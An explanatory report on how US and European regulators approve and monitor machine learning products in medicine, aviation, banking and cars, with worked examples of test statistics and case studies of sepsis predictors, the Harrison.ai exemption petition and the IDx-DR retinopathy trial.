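# How medical, aviation, financial and automotive regulators have approved and monitored machine learning products

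## How regulators let products onto the market

Machine learning makes software by fitting a program to data instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Regulated industries have used such software for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, keeps a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. The list starts in 1995 and had about 1,450 entries by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Banks score borrowers with machine learning models, carmakers use them for driver assistance, and aviation suppliers have begun to seek certification for them.

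Medical, aviation, financial and automotive regulators had to decide on machine learning products years before any regulator had power over general-purpose AI, which can do many tasks its maker did not list in advance. They mostly applied laws written for other products.

### A model from training to drift

Suppose a company builds a program to flag chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The company collects 50,000 old X-rays, and radiologists mark whether each one shows a collapsed lung. These marked X-rays are the training data. The model is a long formula that turns an image's brightness values into a score between 0 and 1, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the scores are useless. Training software runs the images through the formula, compares each score with the radiologist's mark,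 and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Nobody writes down what a collapsed lung looks like. The result is a file of weights, and an engineer who reads it learns almost nothing about which X-rays the model will get wrong.

The maker has to test the product on separate data, because a model can score well on its training images by fitting their quirks and then do badly on new patients, a fault known as overfitting. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* (2024) defines this test set as data not used to train the algorithm. According to the official principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, both the training and test sets should resemble the patients on whom doctors will use the product. The maker then checks the model's results against what the FDA calls a reference standard,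 the best available way of establishing a patient's true condition, such as a CT scan. Any errors in the reference standard will make the test result less accurate.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose the model flags every X-ray that scores above 0.5, and 100 of the 1,000 patients in the test set have a collapsed lung.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
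| Model flags the X-ray | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag (855 out of 900, or 95%). The maker can raise either number by moving the threshold, but doing so lowers the other. Either number alone is therefore nearly meaningless, since a model that flags every X-ray has a sensitivity of 100%.

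A doctor can't tell from either number how often a flag is right. In this test set, 90 of the 135 flags are right, or two in three. In a clinic where only one patient in 100 has a collapsed lung, the same model would produce 90 correct flags and 495 false ones among 10,000 patients, so about 15% of its flags would be right. This is one reason why regulators approve a product for an intended use, meaning its stated purpose, users and conditions, rather than approving the software for any use.

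Before release, the maker can lock the model so that its weights do not change in use and the same X-ray always gets the same score. The maker may later update the model by retraining it on more images, which produces new weights, by changing the threshold, or by adding a new type of input. Even without an update, a locked model can get worse through drift, which happens when the images it receives no longer resemble its training data, for example because the hospital buys a different scanner or starts to see older patients. Sensitivity might fall from 90% to 80%, and the hospital will find out only if somebody keeps comparing the model's flags with the eventual diagnoses.

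### Who decides, and when

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a medical device can be sold through premarket review, in which the maker supplies test results and FDA staff judge them. The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes, and most AI-enabled devices have been placed in the middle one. Makers of these devices generally seek 510(k) clearance by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, or use the De Novo route if the device is novel and of low or moderate risk. High-risk devices need a fuller approval, with clinical evidence. Once a device is on sale, the maker must report adverse events. The FDA can order a recall, which is a formal correction or removal of a product already in use, if the device is likely to cause serious harm, but makers start most recalls themselves. For software, the correction is often an update.

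Aircraft also need a public authority's approval before they reach the market, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. The applicant produces the evidence and the authority judges whether it is enough. Aviation differs in the kind of evidence required. Its software standards assume that engineers specify each behaviour in advance and can trace it into the code, as three industry engineers, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Behaviour cannot be traced in that way into a machine learning model's weights, so EASA has added a new category, learning assurance, which means documented evidence that the data, training and testing meet set objectives. If an unsafe condition turns up in service, the authority can issue an airworthiness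 directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft.

In banking, the firm usually decides for itself whether to use a model, though there are exceptions, such as the models that some large banks use to calculate their required capital. The bank's own validators, or outsiders it hires, check a model, generally before its first use, and the bank owns the evidence. The regulator supervises the bank by examining it, including how it manages its models, but does not approve each model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026, is not enforceable in itself, but supervisors can act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor model management.

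Europe and the United States let cars onto the market in nearly opposite ways. Europe uses type approval, in which a public authority certifies before sale that a vehicle design or component meets the rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), this applies to all new vehicles and their systems and components. A manufacturer applies to one national authority, and the certificate is generally valid in every member state, according to *Type Approval process* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The manufacturer supplies data, which the authority or a designated test laboratory checks, and either may run its own tests. The regulation also widened the powers that apply after approval. Member states must now spot-check vehicles already on the market and publish the results, according to the VDA, the German car industry's association.

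In the United States the maker certifies its own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards, and the maker must use "reasonable care" in declaring that a vehicle meets them, then fix a permanent label to it. NHTSA does not issue type approvals or certify any vehicle, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Instead, its staff buy new cars from ordinary dealerships and send them to contract laboratories for testing. This programme has run since 1968, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 description of its compliance office. A maker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell the agency, and NHTSA can also determine that a defect exists and order a recall at the maker's expense. Equipment that no standard covers needs no certification, but the maker must still remedy any safety defect in it. This matters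 a good deal for driving software, which changes faster than standards.

Self-certification is a form of regulation that differs from premarket review mainly in when the regulator reads the evidence. In all four fields, the firm that wants to sell or use the product supplies most of that evidence. The FDA reads it before the first sale, a bank examiner reads it some time after the model went into use, and NHTSA may never read it unless one of its own tests or a pattern of crashes gives it a reason to.

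### Why updates strain all of them

These arrangements work best when a product does not change after it is assessed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device "at a point in time" and expects it to remain largely unchanged. The label on an American car certifies that the car met the standards in force on its date of manufacture, and the label stays the same even if the car receives new driving software three years later. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's 2024 roadmap reserves initial approvals for models that are not updated after deployment. EASA does not automatically carry over a certification when the applicant changes the hardware or software on which the model runs. Banks can change models more freely because their validators can recheck them without asking anyone for permission. The burden then falls on the validators and on examiners,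 who may be reviewing documents for a version the bank has already replaced.

Retraining can alter millions of weights at once, so the maker cannot recheck only the part that changed. Suppose the retrained X-ray model catches 92 of the 100 collapsed lungs in the test set, where the old one caught 90. The new model may have caught two more and missed none that the old one caught, or it may have caught six new ones and missed four that the old one caught. If those four patients all came from one hospital, the new model is worse for that hospital. Repeated testing also makes the test set a less independent check, because each time the maker uses it to choose the better of two versions, the choice depends a little on the particulars of that set.

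A regulator can require a new review for every significant change, as the FDA's rules generally do, but reviews take time. For European carmakers, RDW's *Change type approval or data* gives a processing time of a few weeks to several months. These delays give manufacturers a reason to save up fixes or leave known weaknesses in place. If a regulator instead lets every update through unchecked, the product on the market gradually comes to differ from the one it examined.

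Regulators have looked for something in between. In 2022 the US Congress authorized the predetermined change control plan, in which a device maker lists future changes in advance and the FDA authorizes the list along with the device. For cars, the European Union inspects the maker's process for issuing updates. It requires carmakers to have a software update management system, reasoning that an update to one system may affect other approved systems in the same vehicle. According to RDW's *Software updates*, the authority or its test laboratory audits the management system, and RDW then certifies it.

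### How much a clean record proves

Makers and regulators often point to a run of use without failures. Such a run can put an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose the X-ray model catches every collapsed lung in 300 patients who have one. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the miss rate.

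The general version is the rule of three. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that treating the limit as the frequency of a side effect can make some side effects look more common than they are.

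The rule requires a lot of testing when failures are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organization RAND, used the same reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse than human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

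In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defended its approval of FSD Supervised, a Tesla system that takes over several driving tasks while a human driver watches the road. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". With no incidents over that distance, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about three per 24 million kilometres, or 20 per 100 million miles. RDW does not define "relevant incidents", but if the phrase covers every injury, that limit is well below the American injury rate, and the record is some evidence of safety, at least for the car and its supervising driver together. The record provides almost no evidence about deaths, because the limit is about eighteen times the American death rate.

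This arithmetic relies on assumptions that real products often break. It assumes that trials are independent, but 300 X-rays from 30 patients, ten each, may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. That would put the ceiling on the failure rate nearer 10% than 1%. It also assumes that conditions stay the same, so kilometres driven on dry roads are poor evidence about driving on ice. Strictly, an update resets *n* to zero, because the earlier failure-free trials tested the old weights.

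The rule also holds only if someone notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, advises medical reviewers who see a claim of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. A missed collapsed lung enters the count only if a later scan reveals it and someone reports it to the maker. If doctors discover only half of the misses, 300 cases with no known miss put the upper limit on the miss rate at 2%, not the 1% the rule gives.

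## Deciding which medical software must be reviewed

The FDA reviews medical devices, so it must first decide whether a program is one. If it isn't, the maker does not have to send the agency an application, test results or reports of harm. US law defines a device largely by what its maker intends it for, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so the same software can be a device for one use but not for another. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on software that advises doctors, a program that analyses pictures of the retina is not a device if it is meant to control entry to a building. It would be a device if the maker sold it to detect eye disease.

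### The exclusions in the Cures Act

Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Four of the Act's five exclusions, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, cover hospital administration, healthy living (if the software has nothing to do with a disease), electronic patient records, and the storage or display of data. These are fairly easy to apply. The fifth exclusion, for clinical decision support, is harder. As the FDA interprets it, the software must meet four conditions:

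1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and leaves the decision to that person.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

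The chest X-ray model in the earlier example fails the first condition, as does any other program that reads scans. This is probably one reason radiology is so prominent on the FDA's list of authorized devices.

The line is less clear outside imaging. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between the two. Hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings count as a pattern, as do five successive intervals between heartbeats.

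A machine learning model can meet the fourth condition even though nobody can read its reasoning from its weights. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the method, the data and the validation results in plain language, and show the doctor which facts about the patient bear on the recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It remains a device because the maker does not adequately disclose its inputs, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most. A maker can therefore avoid premarket review partly by telling doctors more. That is a reasonable incentive, but no FDA reviewer checks the maker's account before doctors start to rely on it.

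### What the FDA changed in 2026

In 2022 the FDA stated in guidance that software giving a risk score or the probability of a condition should be regulated as a device, as MedTech Dive reported. It revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction later that month. It did not ask for public comment before the revision, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

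The main change affects software that gives a single answer, such as one diagnosis or one score. The FDA still interprets the third condition as requiring a choice of options, so this software fails it. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA now applies enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not enforce requirements that legally apply. The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate". At a town hall in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the policy covers a single risk score where providing one is clinically appropriate, but this repeats the undefined term and so gives makers little guidance.

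In the FDA's examples, a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can go on sale without review. If the same program predicts events in the next 24 hours, it needs review, because the doctor has too little time to check its reasoning. People in a hurry are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system suggests. A program that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings doesn't need review either, unless it also analyses the image. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is still regulated as a medical device.

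The FDA revised its policy on general wellness products the same day. According to the *National Law Review*, the agency will not focus its oversight on products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revised guidance changed. The FDA kept many of its existing policies and did not fundamentally deregulate, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). According to a second article in the *National Law Review*, the agency loosened positions it had defended a year earlier, when it refused a petition against the previous version. The change is substantial for single risk scores, at least, because the FDA now leaves alone some software that it wanted to regulate in 2022. It has only declined to enforce the law, so it could reverse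 this without Congress.

### Two sepsis predictors

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that can detect sepsis early. Two such programs reached hospitals in very different ways.

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 7% involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, was 0.63. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 1,709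 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%) and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the study said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected what the staff already knew. The Michigan results came from only one hospital, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests elsewhere found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

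Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients, but most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. On Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. The score needed to catch 60% varied from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be badly wrong for another.

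The Sepsis ImmunoScore was the first AI sepsis tool the FDA authorized. Its maker, the Chicago company Prenosis, applied through the De Novo route in May 2023, and the FDA (2024) authorized it on 2 April 2024. The score is intended to be ordered once by a doctor, like a blood test, for a patient with suspected sepsis who is already having a blood culture.

The FDA's published summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, describes a locked model that Prenosis trained on 2,366 patients and tested on 746 others at three hospitals. The model achieved an AUC of 0.81, above the goal of 0.75 that the company had set. The summary gives results by risk category for 698 of the test patients.

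| Risk category | Patients | Had sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 13% |
| High | 276 | 101 | 37% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 70% |

The FDA's reviewers worried about the seven sepsis patients in the low category, because a reassuring score could delay treatment. They accepted the risk after a further analysis found that none of the seven had died in hospital and one had needed intensive care within a day.

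These figures don't show that the reviewed product is more accurate. The ImmunoScore's 0.81 is no better than the second Epic model's results, but the two are hardly comparable because they come from different groups of patients. Doctors already suspected sepsis in every ImmunoScore patient, whereas Epic's model scores everyone in the emergency department or a hospital bed, including many people who are easy to rule out.

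The review of the ImmunoScore produced a public record that outsiders can check. The summary describes the three test hospitals as independent of the sites used for training and tuning, but one of its tables lists two of the three as having supplied patients for tuning. That makes the test somewhat less independent than described. Hospitals had no comparable public document for the first Epic model when they switched it on. The FDA also required Prenosis to keep measuring the ImmunoScore's performance after sale and to tell users the results.

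### The Harrison.ai petition

The next dispute was about software that everyone agreed was a device. US law lets companies ask the FDA to exempt a type of moderate-risk device from 510(k) review. On 22 October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai requested this for four types of software: programs that help diagnose lesions suspected of being cancer, mark suspicious areas on an image, move urgent scans up the queue, or combine detection with diagnosis. Under the proposal, any maker with at least one earlier clearance for this kind of product could have launched others without a new application (Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). In return, makers would have monitored their products after sale, given users more information and limited sales to sites with suitable training.

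In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai said the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and estimated that AI performed only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. It argued that software which looks for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray fits poorly with US evidence requirements. Its own nine US clearances covered 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. It also complained that the FDA counts refused and withdrawn applications but does not systematically track when makers drop findings from a product to get it cleared. If so, the amount of useful software that FDA review has kept from American patients is unknown.

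The FDA published the petition in December and received more than 45 comments. Most opposed it, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Innolitics' *Intelligence Brief March 2026* (2026) found a more even split in a partial count of 20 comments, with six in favour, six against and eight giving conditional support. Some commenters suggested other ways to lighten the burden, such as testing the software alone, without the expensive studies in which many radiologists read the same cases. The American College of Radiology urged the FDA to ensure that any exempted products were safe and effective.

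The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. In its letter, which Carey quotes at length, the agency rejected the idea that an earlier clearance shows a maker can be trusted with the next product. A company that has built a good detector of lung nodules may not know how to collect representative data for brain bleeds, or how to establish which patients really had one. The agency had also looked back at every 510(k) application it cleared under one product code over several years, and found that it had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software.

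Harrison.ai cites the same figures as a sign that the FDA asks for the wrong evidence. The figures support the FDA's narrower point, because earlier clearances clearly had not taught these companies to submit adequate tests. But the hold rate alone doesn't show whether the tests were worth requiring. Judging that would require knowing how often the extra work exposed a fault in the software.

The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a product got worse. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist reading a suspicious mammogram often cannot tell whether the software's flag is correct until the patient has had a biopsy, and by then a wrong flag has already led to the procedure. This objection is probably the most damaging to the proposal, which relied on monitoring after sale. The FDA added that the petition gave it no way to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan, and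 pointed makers towards predetermined change control plans instead.

In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the FDA's parent department had already proposed exempting more than 80 types of device from 510(k) review, including several kinds of radiology AI. It treated the small number of harm reports for these devices in the FDA's database as evidence of safety, although many misses go unreported. The department and the FDA withdrew the proposal that April, after the change of administration. Harrison.ai's proposal was more careful, because it at least offered to collect new evidence.

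### How a wrong decision shows itself

If the FDA wrongly leaves a product outside its review, the agency is unlikely to discover the mistake from its own records. The maker submits no test results, the product does not appear on the list of authorized devices, and the FDA may never receive reports of harm. Outsiders can see only that the product is widely used and has no public record of how well it works. The Epic model was such a product for about three years, until researchers with access to Michigan's patient records tested it. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis predictors without validating them on their own patients.

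Health care organizations can keep using a product after a study publishes bad results about it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 of them were still using the first version of Epic's model.

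## Judging a medical model before it is sold

When the FDA does review a program, it first decides how risky the program is. The risk class largely determines which route the maker takes and how much evidence it has to supply.

### Class and route

Makers of devices in all three risk classes have the same basic duties, called general controls, which include registering with the FDA, running a quality system and reporting adverse events. For Class II, the middle class, the FDA adds special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. High-risk devices, in Class III, generally need a fuller review called premarket approval, in which the maker must show that the particular device is safe and effective.

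The FDA can move a type of device from one class to another. It put some software that marks suspected breast cancers, lung nodules or tooth decay on X-ray images into Class II, as Ridley reports in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. This is partly why so few AI products go through premarket approval.

In a 510(k) application, the maker chooses an earlier device, called the predicate, and compares its intended use, technology and test performance with those of the new device. The technology may differ, as long as the differences raise no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness. The FDA then judges whether the new device is about as safe and effective as the predicate.

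A device in a De Novo request has no predicate, so the FDA weighs its benefits against its risks directly. If the FDA grants the request, it writes special controls for the new type of device, and competitors can then use the first device as a predicate.

On any of these routes, the maker sends the FDA a description of the software, an analysis of what could go wrong, test results and the proposed labelling. Reviewers can put the application on hold and ask for more information. The labelling states which patients, users and equipment the evidence covers. It also gives the test results and any warnings. If a doctor uses the product on other patients, the FDA has not reviewed evidence for that use.

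### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR, a program built by the Iowa company IDx, was the first AI system that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis by itself. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage caused by diabetes, and is used in ordinary doctors' offices. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. The doctor gets a result that says either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months, and no doctor has to look at the photographs.

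The FDA dates IDx's De Novo request to 12 January 2018 and granted it 89 days later, on 11 April. The agency had expedited the review after giving the product breakthrough status, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018).

The main evidence was a trial that ran at ten primary care sites from January to July 2017 and enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, and the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the results and the agency's reasoning. IDx paid for the trial, and the paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to the software and the results until the data were final.

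Existing clinic staff took the photographs. None had photographed an eye before, and each received four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software immediately flagged any that were too poor to use. After three failed attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.

The reference standard was much more elaborate. A professional photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures with a different camera and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. They counted a patient as having "more than mild" disease if the worse eye reached level 35 on a standard severity scale or had a harmful swelling of the central retina.

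Not every patient ended up in the main analysis:

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 900 |
| Completed all procedures | 892 |
| Left out because the reading centre had no complete grading | 40 |
| Left out because the software gave no usable result | 33 |
| Analysed | 819 |

The software flagged 173 of the 198 analysed patients who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It cleared 556 of the 621 who did not have it, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial had recruited extra patients with poor blood sugar control to find enough cases, but adjusting for this changed the results only slightly, to a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

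IDx had discussed thresholds of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity with the FDA in advance, and both results were higher. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 81.1%, so the trial passed this test comfortably but did not establish that the true sensitivity is above 85%. For specificity the lower limit was 86.5%, which does support a true value above 82.5%.

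The headline sensitivity also leaves out the patients whose photographs the software could not use. These were 33 of the 852 patients with a complete reference grading, or 4%, and ten of the 33 had the disease. (The FDA's summary gives 38 in some places and 33 in others, without explanation.) If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls to 173 out of 208, or 83%. If the clinic refers all 33 to a specialist, sensitivity is 88%, but 23 of the referrals are unnecessary. Under the labelling, doctors should retest or refer such patients immediately, so the 88% figure is closer to what should happen.

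Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all 40 patients without a complete reference grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That is below the 85% threshold but above the formal minimum.

IDx also checked whether the software's result depended on who took the picture. Three operators using two cameras photographed 24 patients ten times each. For 23 of the patients, the software gave the same result every time it gave one. For the remaining patient, it gave a different result once.

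The FDA was most concerned about the risk of missed cases, but it reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could still find it. The results partly support this, because the software flagged every patient at level 43 or above, including all 16 with the most advanced form. But it missed 3 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The FDA's reasoning also depends on patients coming back for screening, and IDx built the product because so many do not.

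The labelling warns that the software looks only for diabetic retinopathy. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five. A patient told that the eye test was negative could easily think it had ruled out other eye diseases too.

### The same figures in a clinic

About 24% of the analysed patients had the disease, partly because of the extra recruitment. Many clinics will see a lower rate. If the rate is 10%, and the sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the results for 1,000 patients with usable photographs would be:

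| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 87 | 94 | 181 |
| Software says screen again in 12 months | 13 | 806 | 819 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 referrals, 87 (48%) would be correct, compared with 73% in the trial. Negative results would be correct 98% of the time, compared with 96% in the trial.

Whether 94 unnecessary referrals are too many depends on how many patients would have had their eyes examined anyway. Doctors already recommend a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes, so a false alarm mostly leads to a visit that the patient should have made regardless. If most of the clinic's patients would have skipped that visit, the software finds many cases that nobody would have found. If they would all have gone, it mainly saves 819 visits and misses 13 cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier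 studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had a sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same severity scale. Those studies used other patients, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that ophthalmologists would also miss many cases.

### Tests on stored scans

Few radiology products have been tested in a trial like this. The a2z-Abdo-Triage, a recent example of what makers bring to the FDA, received 510(k) clearance in September 2026. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports that it checks CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis for ten findings, including appendicitis, so that urgent scans can move up the queue. In November the FDA cleared the a2z-Omni-Triage, which covers nine findings. Both products assist a radiologist, who still reads the scans. IDx-DR replaces the human reader, so the FDA can reasonably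 require more evidence for it.

Makers of radiology software usually test it on old scans collected from several hospitals. Radiologists decide what each scan shows. The maker then runs the locked model on the scans and compares the results with acceptance criteria or with the predicate's performance. This is far cheaper than a trial, and the maker can include cases of rare conditions that a trial would take years to collect.

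A 2025 audit in *JAMA Health Forum* covered the 691 devices on the FDA's list that were authorized from September 1995 to July 2023, 77% of them in radiology. Of the 305 whose public summaries gave the timing of data collection, 252 relied only on existing data. The median sample size, where the summaries gave one, was 300. If half of 300 scans show the condition and the software finds 90% of those, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about five percentage points either way. If the 150 positive scans are spread evenly over ten findings, the margin for each is about 15 points.

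A test on stored scans can't show whether clinic staff will take usable images, whether radiologists will respond well to the alerts, or whether patients will benefit. It can also overstate the software's accuracy if the maker picks clear-cut cases. In an earlier laboratory test on stored images, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97%, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the beginners' photographs and partly to the way the trial recruited patients. The reference standard also mattered, because the laboratory experts had graded the same flat images that the software analyzed. Some disease that neither could detect therefore did not count as a miss, which suggests that the laboratory figure overstated the software's sensitivity.

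### What is on the FDA's list

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list had about 1,450 entries in early June, but the FDA adds entries in batches, so the increase is a poor measure of the pace of new authorizations. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 authorizations from April to June, down from 91 in the same months of 2025.

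Nearly all of these devices took the 510(k) route. By the end of 2025 it accounted for 1,376 of 1,430 entries, or 96%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The other 54 came through De Novo or premarket approval. Of the 86 authorizations in the second quarter of 2026, 84 were 510(k) clearances and two were De Novo.

These totals count authorizations, so a product can appear again each time its maker gets clearance for a changed version. The FDA finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms or by device type, and it warns that the list may be incomplete, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* explains. A device might therefore be missing if its maker describes the model only as "an algorithm". As of June 2026, the FDA did not seem to have authorized any device that uses generative AI.

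### What outsiders can check

FDA reviewers see much more than the public does. For IDx-DR, the company gave them a hazard analysis, design specifications, a list of unresolved faults, cybersecurity documents, and test protocols with pass and fail criteria. The public summary lists these documents and states that they were adequate but does not reproduce them. According to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, the FDA's July 2025 update to its AI list linked to summaries of safety and effectiveness but left out most of what applicants had submitted.

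The *JAMA Health Forum* researchers read the FDA's decision summaries for all 691 devices and recorded what each one disclosed:

| Information | Summaries that gave it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53%) |
| Sample size | 323 (47%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24%) |
| Specificity | 152 (22%) |
| Any check for bias, such as results by sex or age | 60 (9%) |
| Demographic make-up of the study population | 31 (4%) |
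| Effects on patients' health | 3 (under 1%) |

Only six summaries reported a randomized trial. After 2021, the share of summaries with a check for bias rose from 2.5% to 19%, and the share reporting measures of efficacy rose from 24% to 36%. But the share that gave the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

Some of these numbers look worse than they are, because the FDA's list includes whole CT and PET scanners with an AI component, as well as software that measures or cleans up images. Sensitivity and specificity don't suit many of these products, so there is no reason to expect all 691 summaries to report them. The lack of demographic information is harder to excuse, because almost any medical product can work better for some patients than for others.

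Researchers writing in *JAMA Network Open* found that a clinical performance study was available at the time of clearance for 505 of 903 devices, or 56%, as Hayes (2025) reports in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*. Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere looked beyond the FDA's documents, searching a trial registry and the medical literature for 1,357 devices. They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

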